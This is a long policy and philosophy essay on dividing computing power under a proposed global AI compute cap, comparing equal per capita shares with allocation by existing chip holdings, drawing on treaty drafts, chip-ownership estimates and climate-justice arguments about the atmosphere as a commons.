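# Who should get the computing power allowed under a global AI cap: equal shares or returns to investors

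## What a global compute cap limits and who holds the chips now

A global compute cap is a proposed international limit on the computing power, or compute, that developers may use for artificial intelligence. Since 2023, several researchers have drafted treaties or permit schemes that would impose one, mostly for safety. A cap would make compute scarce, so someone would have to decide who may use the permitted amount. Some people would give everyone in the world an equal claim to it, as some philosophers do with the atmosphere. Others would give a larger claim to the states and firms that paid for the factories and machines. How this dispute plays out depends on what exactly states limit and who holds the machines at the time.

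### Chips, training and the reason for a limit

AI systems run on specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Few companies can supply them. Firms such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design the chips, and factories called fabs make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Technology companies install the chips in clusters of thousands, in datacentres that supply electricity and cooling. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put 2026 spending on these clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, roughly 2 per cent of the country's GDP.

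Developers use the chips to train a model and then to run it. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. They usually measure a chip's speed against Nvidia's H100, which on paper performs 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Other chips are converted into H100-equivalents in proportion to their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for instance, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3. A thousand H100s at full paper speed would need about six days to perform 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the figure that recurs in the treaty drafts. Real runs take longer because chips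 seldom reach their paper speed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that ever larger runs will produce AI far more capable than people, which would pursue goals nobody chose and could leave humanity extinct or powerless. They want to stop the development of such systems until researchers know how to control them. They add that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including misuse of AI and mass unemployment. They set their limit low because nobody knows at what scale of training the danger begins.

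Compute is the AI input that governments can most easily control. According to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, this is mainly because inspectors can detect large datacentres, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and anyone can count operations per second. Data and algorithms are much harder to keep from people. But FLOP is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time.

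### A ceiling on each run

The simplest kind of cap is a run threshold, which limits the FLOP that any single training run may use. Miotti (2023) drafted one of the earliest in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under his treaty, states would prohibit any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and would regulate systems above 10^21. A yearly conference would review these thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. The treaty does not limit the world's total compute, so a state could own as many chips and train as many smaller systems as it liked, provided it reported its large concentrations of hardware.

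Scher and colleagues choose the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Existing chips would stay in use, mainly to run existing models, and fabs could keep making new chips while inspectors track the output. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would take about a year to perform 10^24 FLOP.

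Neither draft needs quotas, because neither sets a total that companies must share. If one company trains a model just under the ceiling, every other company may still do the same.

A limit on the size of training runs still burdens some parties far more than others. A state whose firms have never trained anything near 10^24 FLOP gives up only the option to do so later, while a company with larger runs under way has to stop them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ceiling would rule out repeating the training of some fairly modest recent models.

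The two drafts also treat existing models differently. Miotti would have states prohibit possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, so the owners of large existing models would lose them. Scher and colleagues forbid only new training above it. On their terms, a company that trained a very large model before the treaty keeps it, and a latecomer may never lawfully train one at the same scale. This protects past holdings even though the treaty allocates no shares. A latecomer that objected could ask for compensation or access to the older models, but not for a larger quota.

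### A total to divide

An aggregate cap limits everyone's combined compute, so more for one user means less for others. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph bases the design of such a cap on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It limits the total compute those runs may use in a given period, and developers must obtain permits for each unit of compute their own runs require. Independent evaluators assign each developer a risk multiplier, which changes the number of permits it needs. For example, with an invented multiplier of 1.5, a developer would need 150 permits for a run of 100 units, while one with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80. Developers may trade permits,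 and Christoph expects this to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses.

His cap covers only high-stakes training, not the ordinary running of finished models. He concedes that developers might split up their work to stay below the thresholds, and that "compute is not harm". Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a similar instrument for a different purpose. They object that the industry's reliance on scale has marginalized academics and smaller companies and raised energy use, and they want a market that rewards efficiency. Someone who adopts a cap for their reasons might well want small users to have the permits, whereas a safety regulator may care only that total compute stays within the limit.

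AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, recommends a far larger scheme called Plan A. The United States and China locate the world's chips and move them into datacentres that each side can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario. Both countries then raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and the participating countries limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the terms, under which the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a podcast interview with Kokotajlo,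 describe the effect as holding economic growth to one doubling a year.

A cap of five billion H100-equivalents would be about 290 times the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, so a global cap need not reduce the computing power that already exists. It binds, and makes permits valuable, whenever people want more computing power than it allows, and in Plan A they want much more.

Plan A also sets a cap for each country, which is in effect a national quota. The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot quotas to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because he sees no figure on which the two powers would naturally settle. He argues that a per capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. The positions would probably reverse for chips, because the United States holds most of them but has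 a small share of the world's population, so caps based on existing holdings would suit it very well. A government may therefore support a rule for dividing the cap only while that rule favours it.

No government appears to have adopted a run threshold or an aggregate cap as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. The closest thing to national quotas was a unilateral American rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* analyses. It capped exports of compute to a middle group of countries called Tier 2 and required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute at home. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, four months after its introduction, according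 to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. The rule was meant to preserve an American advantage and did not limit the world's compute or America's own, so it is weak evidence of how countries would bargain over a shared total.

### Who holds the compute

Any rule that refers to existing chip holdings needs a count of them, and the available counts measure different things. The newest national figures, published on 27 October 2026, come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a figure that includes the chips China makes itself.

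An older estimate from Epoch AI, still widely cited, put the United States' share of the performance of the world's AI clusters at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. The estimate adds up the individual large clusters in a database, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it, presents the American 75 per cent as a share of its own dataset. The American share is nearly the same on the newer measure. China's is lower, but this is not evidence that its share fell, because the methods differ.

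The Chinese figure is the less reliable of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Their median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. If quotas were based on holdings, the Chinese government could claim credit for the smuggled chips only by declaring them.

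Ownership is even more concentrated by company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. Epoch counts compute under its owner wherever it is located, so an American company's datacentre abroad counts as the American company's. The dataset's Chinese total covers compute bought by companies based in China, whether or not the state was involved, and excludes smuggled chips.

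Many of the best-known AI developers own hardly any of this compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs from cloud companies, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. If regulators gave permits to owners, the developers would have to bargain with the cloud companies. If they gave permits to users, the cloud companies could not run machines they had paid for without their customers' consent. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers at all. Google and Meta, for example, use large amounts to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. A cap on every AI chip would cover that use, while Christoph's cap on high-stakes training would not.

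The stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that rate about 70 per cent of capacity at any time is less than a year old. Epoch AI, which measures the chips sold each quarter, finds slower growth, of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Quotas based on holdings one year before a treaty was signed would therefore ignore most of the computing power it governed, while quotas based on holdings at signature would encourage everyone to buy chips during the negotiations.

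### What there is to share

People who argue about fair shares of compute may mean shares of any of four things, and deciding how to divide one does not settle how to divide the others.

Chips are the most tangible thing to share. Treaty parties could send them to countries that have few, or build new datacentres there. A datacentre in Kenya owned by an American company would give Kenya tax revenue, jobs and perhaps some legal control over the building, but Kenya would not own the compute. Chips also wear out and go out of date, and a country with neither fabs nor a willing supplier could not replace its share.

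A permit is the right to build or use a unit of compute, and permits and chips can have different owners. A country that has permits but no chips can sell the permits or rent someone else's machines, while a firm without permits has to leave its chips idle.

Permits raise money when a public body auctions them or when a holder who received them free sells them. Governments could divide that money by a separate rule even if the permits went to the highest bidders. Both Christoph and Kokotajlo's group have plans for the revenue, and neither would simply leave it with the companies.

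Access to AI services is what most people would notice. Someone with no chip, permit or dividend can still use a model that runs on another continent, and most AI users are in that position. Under Miotti's treaty, the parties promise to collaborate on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI worldwide, though the treaty does not specify how. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries other than the United States and China receive datacentres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they get little say.

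These goods are only partly interchangeable. Money can buy access if someone is willing to sell it. A government that wants compute for its own defence or intelligence services may see little use in a dividend, and may not trust a foreign datacentre to keep serving it in a crisis.

### A worked example

To compare rules for dividing compute, suppose that the world has 100 identical units of AI chips, held by three blocs of countries. Bloc A has 75 units and 4 per cent of the world's population, Bloc B has 15 units and 17 per cent, and Bloc C has 10 units and the remaining 79 per cent. The blocs roughly resemble the United States, China and everyone else in the May 2025 figures. On the newer estimate, the holdings would be closer to 72, 10 and 18 units.

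The treaty allows only 80 of the 100 units to run. Running a unit for a year costs 1, which includes electricity, staff and a normal return on capital (what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk). Since buyers want more than 80 units' worth of compute, the output of a running unit sells for 3.

Each running unit therefore earns 2 a year more than all its costs. This surplus, the scarcity rent, exists only because of the limit and totals 160 a year across the 80 running units. The total excludes the losses of those who own the 20 idle units, who have already paid for machines that now earn nothing.

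The treaty parties must now hand out 80 permits. If they hand them out in proportion to existing holdings, a practice known as grandfathering, each bloc may run 80 per cent of its chips. If they hand them out in proportion to population, which gives equal per capita shares, the result is very different:

| | Chips held | Share of world population | Permits by existing holdings | Permits by population |
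|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 75 | 4% | 60 | 3.2 |
| Bloc B | 15 | 17% | 12 | 13.6 |
| Bloc C | 10 | 79% | 8 | 63.2 |
| World | 100 | 100% | 80 | 80 |

If permits are allocated by population, Bloc C receives permits for 63.2 units but has chips for only 10. It can use the other 53.2 permits only by selling them or acquiring more chips. Bloc A has chips for 75 units but permits for only about three, so it must buy permits, sell chips or switch nearly all of them off. Bloc B's position is nearly the same under both rules. Both rules allow a total of 80 units to run, so if trade works freely and the cap holds, the choice between them affects who has wealth and control but not how much compute the world uses.

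## Whether capped compute is a commons

In the worked example, Bloc C receives eight permits if the treaty parties allocate them by existing holdings and about 63 if they allocate them by population. Supporters of a population rule often begin by claiming that a cap divides up a commons, in which everyone already has a stake. The claim comes from climate policy, where many philosophers hold that the atmosphere belongs to all of humanity. Whether it also applies to computing power depends on what "commons" means and on what an aggregate cap rations. The question does not arise under a run threshold, which leaves no total to divide.

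### Two meanings of "commons"

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can, at a reasonable cost, keep others from using it. A sandwich has both properties, which makes it a private good. Fish in the open sea are rival, but nobody can easily keep boats away from them, so they are a common-pool resource.

These labels do not determine who owns a good. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, calls the term "private good" deceptive because it means only that a good is rival and excludable. A city council can own houses, which are private goods in this sense, and a family can own a lake whose fish any passing angler could take. Excludability is also a matter of degree and changes with technology. Bovens notes that landowners may have found it harder to keep trespassers out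 before barbed wire.

"Commons" can also mean a set of rules under which a group owns or manages something. Blomfield (2021), in *Land as a global commons?*, distinguishes the two meanings. Lawyers usually reserve the phrase "global commons" for areas outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, whatever their economic properties. She warns that writers who call a resource a global commons because it is rival and hard to fence off also imply that everyone has an equal claim to it. That equal claim is a moral judgement, so it needs an argument beyond the economic description.

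Open access and common ownership are easy to confuse with these terms. Open access means that no rule limits who may use a resource. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about a ruined pasture described open access, while the political economist Elinor Ostrom later documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed under their own rules, some of them for centuries. Common ownership is the moral claim that a resource belongs to everyone together, whatever its legal status. Someone who believes that humanity owns the world's oil is making this claim, even though states tightly restrict access to it.

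Chips are rival, since a chip training one model cannot train another at the same time. They are also easy to withhold, because suppliers can refuse to sell them and cloud companies can cut off a customer. Economists would therefore class compute as a private good. Garrido-Merchán concludes that private control is the default for compute, and that anyone who wants to share it has to build an institution to do so. The European Union has done something like this by pooling publicly owned supercomputers and opening them to European users for AI training.

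Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that societies should treat training compute and large AI models as a commons, which he describes as "rival in production, non-rival in inference" (running a finished model). The model file is non-rival, since any number of people can copy it, but each person who runs it still occupies chips. His main reason is political. He fears that citizens' influence on collective decisions will come to depend on which model they can run. That is a reason to provide compute as a public service, whether or not people already owned it in common.

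A cap on total compute makes it harder to say whether compute is a commons. Inspectors can stop a firm in a participating state from running chips without a permit, but a state that refuses to sign can keep building. Among states, the safe total looks rather like a fishery on the high seas, where each fleet gains by taking more and no fleet can easily stop the others. This explains why governments would need a treaty to hold the total down, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a particular share of the compute the treaty allows.

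### The argument from the atmosphere

The case for common ownership of the atmosphere has a simple form:

1. What no one made belongs to everyone.
2. No one made the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.
3. So that capacity belongs to everyone.

Absorptive capacity means the amount of greenhouse gas that the Earth can take up without dangerous changes to the climate. Anyone who burns coal uses some of it. Many defenders of equal shares argue that nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else, so governments should divide the right to emit equally per person.

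The most contestable part is the opening premise. Hickey, in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*, describes absorptive capacity as a scarce, rival and non-excludable resource that no one owns. This is a weaker claim than that everyone owns it. People may be free to take some of an unowned resource, within moral limits, but if everyone owns it, they may need the others' permission or owe them payment. The premise appeals because people usually defend a claim to something by saying that they made it or got it fairly from someone who did. No one can say this about something that nobody made, so all claims to it look alike.

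Even philosophers who take common ownership seriously disagree about its basis and about whether it implies equal shares. Moellendorf (2011), in *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements*, finds that common property in the atmosphere plausibly follows from two versions of Lockean libertarianism. It has a weaker basis in egalitarian liberalism, although some egalitarian liberals support equal emission rights. Risse (2008), in *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?*, starts from humanity's collective ownership of the Earth but rejects equal per capita emissions. He thinks the most plausible version of collective ownership leads to a mixture of two principles, under which polluters pay and those most able to pay contribute more.

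### The land inside the borders

Blomfield's best-known objection, summarised in the University of Bristol post *Sharing the world's natural resources*, is that the ocean, soils and vegetation absorb carbon dioxide, while the atmosphere does not. The ocean poses little problem for the argument because many people already regard it as a global commons, but most forests and soils lie inside states. Her article on land cites an estimate that soils and vegetation removed nearly 30 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 2008 and 2017.

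Even if no one made a resource, some people may have a better claim to it than others. Brazilians did not make the Amazon rainforest, but they could reasonably ask for a larger emissions allowance because it lies in their territory and because they give up farmland and other development to preserve it. Blomfield thinks that indigenous inhabitants may have a special say as well. If such claims have any weight, the earth's capacity to absorb emissions is not a single resource to which everyone has the same claim.

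One reply in defense of common ownership comes from cosmopolitans, who think that a person's country of birth should not affect what they are owed as a matter of justice. They can say that a forest's location is an accident. Blomfield grants that this is appealing but points out that if Brazil has no special claim to its forest, it is hard to see why Britain should have one to its shale gas or Iceland to its geothermal heat.

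The philosopher Chris Armstrong replies that sharing a forest's absorptive capacity does not disturb the people who live there, since they can keep the trees while outsiders emit. Blomfield answers that governments and agencies sometimes interfere with forests, and that conservation schemes have reportedly displaced communities. Armstrong still seems right about how forests ordinarily work. Winds mix gases from different countries, so no country could reserve its trees for its own emissions.

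McLaughlin's *Global egalitarianism and climate change* (2024) gives a practical reason for treating the various sinks as one resource. Critics such as Simon Caney hold that justice concerns a person's total package of goods, so there is no fair share of emissions taken alone. McLaughlin objects that without a fair share nobody can say that a country has used too much, which would remove one of the main supports for the widespread belief that early industrialisers owe something for their past emissions. He claims only that egalitarians may have good reason to adopt a separate rule for emissions, not that he has proved the shares should be equal.

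Blomfield's objection is stronger for chips than for forests. Like forests, fabs and datacentres stand inside states, but unlike most of the Amazon, they exist because people paid for them. Armstrong's reply does not work for chips, because a datacentre's owner cannot use chips that are busy with someone else's work, whereas a forest's inhabitants lose nothing when their trees absorb a foreign power station's gases. McLaughlin's reply would help if AI had something like a sink, with a limited capacity that developers use up.

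### Chips, risk and permits

Governments already ration several things that might resemble capped compute. Two strong transmitters on the same radio frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so states issue licences for the radio spectrum, and many now auction them to mobile phone companies. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay over the same point on the ground and also need spacing to avoid interference. States coordinate their positions through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Fishing quotas limit the catch so that enough fish survive to breed. New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxi licences, or medallions, since 1937.

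| What governments ration | Equipment people made | What sets the limit | What the law creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | Transmitters | Interference between signals | Frequency licence |
| Geostationary orbit | Satellites | Spacing between satellites | Right to an orbital position |
| Fisheries | Boats and nets | How fast the fish breed | Catch quota |
| City taxis | Cars | Room on the streets, or drivers' incomes | Taxi licence |
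| Compute under an aggregate cap | Chips | A judgement about tolerable AI risk | Permit |

Chips are the least promising candidate for common ownership. People designed them, built the fabs and paid for the machines, so the argument that the atmosphere belongs to everyone because nobody made it doesn't apply to them. Hardly anyone thinks that a fishing boat belongs to everyone because the fish do, or that a taxi became common property when the city limited licences. A critic could answer that AI also depends on things that nobody in the industry made. Garrido-Merchán, for example, notes that developers train their most advanced models on the writing and images of much of humanity. But that would support a claim on the models or the profits from them, not on the chips.

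The closest AI equivalent to the climate system's absorptive capacity is the amount of AI risk the world can bear. Blomfield (2016), in *Historical Use of the Climate Sink*, borrows a picture of the climate system as a bin. Emissions do no dangerous damage until the bin is full, and the question is how much each party may put in. If AI risk works the same way, a compute cap would be an estimate of the bin's size, and the permits would divide up the space.

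She admits that the picture is too simple even for the climate. There may be no clear point at which harm begins, and the size of the bin changes, for example when people cut down forests. These problems are much worse for AI. Nobody knows how much compute would fill the bin, and because algorithms keep improving, a cap that left the right amount of room one year could leave too much the next.

Climate policy also has a common unit, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it. Christoph praises compute as a measure because cloud companies already record it by the hour for each chip, and he compares this with measuring carbon at the smokestack. But he concedes that compute is not itself harm, which is why he uses risk multipliers. A datacentre that chooses advertisements may use as many chips for a year as one that trains a model capable of helping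 someone build a weapon. A single badly chosen training run might cause a disaster that thousands of harmless runs together would not. The AI risk that the world can bear may therefore not fill up like a bin as more compute is used.

Uncertainty about a limit should not by itself rule out a claim to common ownership. Fisheries managers set catches from rough estimates of the stock, and the carbon budget depends on a political choice about how much warming to accept. The number of usable satellite positions depends partly on antenna quality, so a limit can change with technology and still apply to something no one made. But biologists can survey a fish stock, and climate scientists can turn a temperature limit into a range of allowable emissions. No one can yet turn an acceptable chance of catastrophe into a number of chips with comparable confidence. The case for dividing a worldwide risk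 budget as common property is incomplete until someone can.

People may also have made some of this capacity. The world can probably tolerate more computing when developers have better safeguards, which people have to invent and pay for. Foresters can also enlarge the carbon sink, but most of it existed before anyone tried. No one knows how much of the world's tolerance for AI would exist without deliberate safety work.

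That leaves the permits, which do not exist until a treaty creates them. This does not settle the argument from common ownership, because every licence in the table is also a legal creation. A catch quota exists only because a government wrote a rule, but it divides up fish that no one made. The argument therefore also depends on what a permit gives access to and why the authorities limited it.

Whether a permit rations a shared resource depends on the reason for the limit. A city that limits taxis because its streets are full is rationing road space, which residents share, but a city that limits them to protect drivers' incomes is only restricting competition. A compute permit under a safety cap would ration whatever room there is for risky computing. It would be harder to identify a shared resource behind the permits in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which aims at efficiency, not safety.

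Even if capped compute were a commons, that would not settle how to divide the permits. Bovens describes a lake where fishers have invested in boats of different sizes, and argues that they may acquire unequal rights to the catch through use. Iceland first gave out its fishing quotas largely according to past catches. The fact that no one made a resource may also not be enough to show that the whole world owns it. No one made the radio spectrum, but states license the frequencies over their own territory and keep the proceeds. That practice may be unjust, but anyone who relies on the argument from the atmosphere has to explain why it should apply to compute permits but not to spectrum.

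### Claims to something a treaty creates

If no natural resource underlies the permits, chip owners can argue that there is no common claim to them. Before the treaty, Bloc A was free to run all 75 of its units. If the parties grandfather the permits, it may run 60. On this view, the permits preserve part of a freedom Bloc A already had, and giving most of them to other people would take from Bloc A something those people never owned.

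A permit also comes with an assurance that everyone else's computing will stay within the limit. If anyone could add chips freely, competition would eventually push the price of a unit's output down towards its cost of 1. The output sells for 3 because the cap restricts everyone else. New York's taxi medallions worked the same way. The city originally charged a small fee for them, but by 2014 buyers were paying over $1 million for one, chiefly because the city limited the number of yellow cabs.

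The people who accept a limit on compute help create the value of the permits, so they may have a claim to part of it. On a theory of property that Hickey draws from Immanuel Kant, a person can oblige others to respect her property only if they could agree to the arrangement as free and independent people, and she has to respect their property in return. A permit holder relies on everyone in the participating countries to leave their own chips idle or never build them, so those people can fairly ask what they get in return.

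The safety a cap provides does not explain why only permit holders should receive the permit revenue. If the cap prevents a catastrophe, everyone who accepted it has received something worth far more than a share of that revenue, but permit holders get the same protection and the revenue as well.

The size of each party's claim is much harder to determine. If restraint means leaving chips idle, then under grandfathering Bloc A idles 15 units, Bloc B three and Bloc C two. Sharing the value in those proportions would give Bloc A three-quarters of it, the same as its share of the original chips. If restraint includes forgoing chips that a country would have built later, Bloc C's claim could be far larger, because a long-lasting cap would stop it from catching up. Nobody can measure how many fabs and datacentres poorer countries would have built without a treaty. A country with no chips might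 also contribute by refusing to host hidden datacentres, and its value to the treaty would then depend more on its electricity supply and laws than on its population.

A claim based on accepting the limit also belongs to different people than one based on common ownership, as in the argument from the atmosphere. If humanity owns a resource that no one made, a person in Kenya has a share in it whether or not her government signs anything. If the claim comes from accepting the limit, she has a share only if her country takes part, and her country may have to bargain for it. Plan A is closer to this second case, since other countries receive their benefits in return for following the rules. Its permits go to the highest bidder, and the state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the permits and dividend as equivalent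 to a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income, under which a small group would still own the machines. A government can adopt such a policy without holding that compute is a commons, just as it can tax houses without treating them as common property.

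## The argument for equal shares

Everyone in the world may have some claim to the compute a cap allows, either because nobody made the capacity behind it or because everyone has accepted the limit. That claim alone would not tell the treaty parties how much to give each person. Two heirs can both have a claim to an estate and yet be entitled to very different parts of it. Supporters of equal per capita shares therefore need a further argument, and they can borrow one from the climate debate. Caney (2012) writes in *Just Emissions* that the equal per capita view is perhaps the dominant one among environmental philosophers and activists, though he rejects it himself.

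### From a common claim to an equal one

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and placed Brazil, China and India near the top. It had credited each country with part of what oceans, forests and soils absorb, in proportion to the country's emissions, so the heaviest polluters received the most credit. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, which divided the credit by population instead. They concluded, according to a critic in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. Grandfathered compute permits would work like the institute's credits, with the most going to the countries that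 have the most chips.

The Centre for Science and Environment's *Equity Primer* also argues that no country had managed to grow without emitting more carbon dioxide, so accepting unequal emissions per person would mean freezing global inequality. The same argument works for chips only if compute matters to growth roughly as much as fossil fuels did. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI study by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), reports that some economists expect AI to have a modest effect on growth, while others think it could speed up growth dramatically within a decade.

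The philosopher Peter Singer makes the general case in his essay "One Atmosphere". He compares the atmosphere to a sink into which a whole village pours its waste. Nobody minds what the neighbours pour away until the sink begins to clog, and then the villagers need a rule. Singer asks why anyone should have a greater claim to the sink than anyone else, and finds no reason to begin from anything but equal shares. Applied to compute, his argument has four steps:

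1. Everyone has a claim to the permitted compute.
2. People with claims to the same thing should receive equal shares, unless some relevant difference between them justifies unequal ones.
3. There is no such difference.
4. So everyone should receive an equal share.

The second step is a presumption of equal shares, so anyone who wants more has to justify it. The presumption appeals widely because most of the obvious differences between people seem irrelevant. Even the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2009), who oppose equal shares in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, find it tempting to think that everyone should begin with the same entitlement wherever they were born. The law professor Amy Sinden (2010) calls equal division of the atmosphere the "unremarkable conclusion" that anyone who thinks seriously about the matter will reach.

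The third step is much harder to defend for compute than for the atmosphere. Moellendorf, in a passage that Caney quotes, supports equal shares of a common resource to which no one has a natural or pre-existing entitlement. Chip owners say they have such an entitlement because they paid for the machines. If the common claim comes from accepting the limit, countries also differ in how much they give up by accepting it. The presumption in favor of equal shares does not defeat either reason for unequal shares, but it requires owners to show why their investment should count, and for how much.

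### Who holds the share

Equal shares could mean equal shares for people or for states. Caney distinguishes fundamental holders of a right, who have it because of their own interests, from derivative holders, who have it only to protect someone else's interests. If people are the fundamental holders, a government receives permits on behalf of its citizens, but if states are, a country of ten thousand people has the same claim as one of a billion.

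The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that Bloc A in the worked example is the United States, Bloc B is China, and Bloc C is the other 191 members of the United Nations. One share per state gives the United States and China about 0.5 per cent each:

| | Share of world population | Permits by population | Permits with one share per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bloc B | 17% | 13.6 | 0.4 |
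| Bloc C | 79% | 63.2 | 79.2 |

The argument for equal shares is better read as calling for equality among persons than among states. If every state received the same share, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get more than 100,000 times as much compute per person as India, with over 1.4 billion. The argument about birthplace counts against this rule. A country could also double its permits by splitting in two. A defender of equal shares for states can point out that states sign treaties, that each must consent, and that each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. But governments would probably still handle the permits if shares were based on population. In the climate schemes that *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation* (2013) describes, countries receive permits and then allocate or sell them to firms.

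The critic of Agarwal and Narain calls population an "unrelated basis" for dividing natural sinks, and adds that poor countries' quotas would grow with their populations. The first objection misses the point of the rule, since its supporters count people because they think people hold the claims. Negotiators can meet the second by fixing the population figures at a chosen year. Population growth matters little for chips anyway, because world population grows by about 1 per cent a year, while the world's AI compute has been more than doubling each year.

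Equal permits would also leave some old advantages in place. Some defenders of equal emissions ignore what countries emitted in the past, while others would give heavy past emitters less than an equal share. A third group would let heavy emitters start with more and come down to equality over time. Past compute use matters because trained models last. If an aggregate cap let companies keep their existing models, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would, an American company with such models would keep an advantage over a Kenyan company with the same permits but no models. A supporter of equal shares who counts past use could give Bloc A fewer than 3.2 permits, or ask its companies to open their older models to others.

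### Compute and everything else people have

Caney believes in global equality, but he objects to equalising emissions separately from other goods. Egalitarians disagree about whether to equalise welfare, resources or opportunities, but they all care about a person's total package of goods. Someone with fewer emission permits can have more of something else. Limiting the argument to natural resources outside any state's borders doesn't avoid this objection. Caney lists eight of these, including seabed minerals, ocean fish, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Someone who believes in equal shares of the global commons should want everyone to have an equal share of their combined value, which doesn't require an equal share of each one.

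He adds that people value emissions for what they make possible. Suppose one person may emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but the state improves the second person's energy efficiency until both get the same amount of energy. The second person is then no worse off. People also value much computing for what it makes possible. A hospital wants accurate readings of its scans, regardless of how many chips produce them. A country whose software needs a quarter less compute can do as much with 75 permits as another can with 100. A country may also be able to get the same result without AI, for example by training more radiologists.

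McLaughlin's reply, that without a fair share nobody can say who has used too much, gives a practical reason for a separate rule. A more principled reply is that most people think some goods should be equal whatever else a person has. Votes are the clearest case, since few people would accept giving a rich citizen fewer votes to offset her wealth. Caney agrees about votes but thinks emission permits are more like restaurant meals and holidays, which people don't need in equal amounts to have equal standing.

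Compute might be more like votes than carbon is. If political influence comes to depend on AI, as Lovén fears, extra money would not make up for a lack of access, just as it doesn't make up for the lack of a vote. But this supports giving citizens access to equally good models rather than giving every country permits in proportion to its population. And many current uses of AI chips, such as choosing advertisements, are much more like using fuel than like voting.

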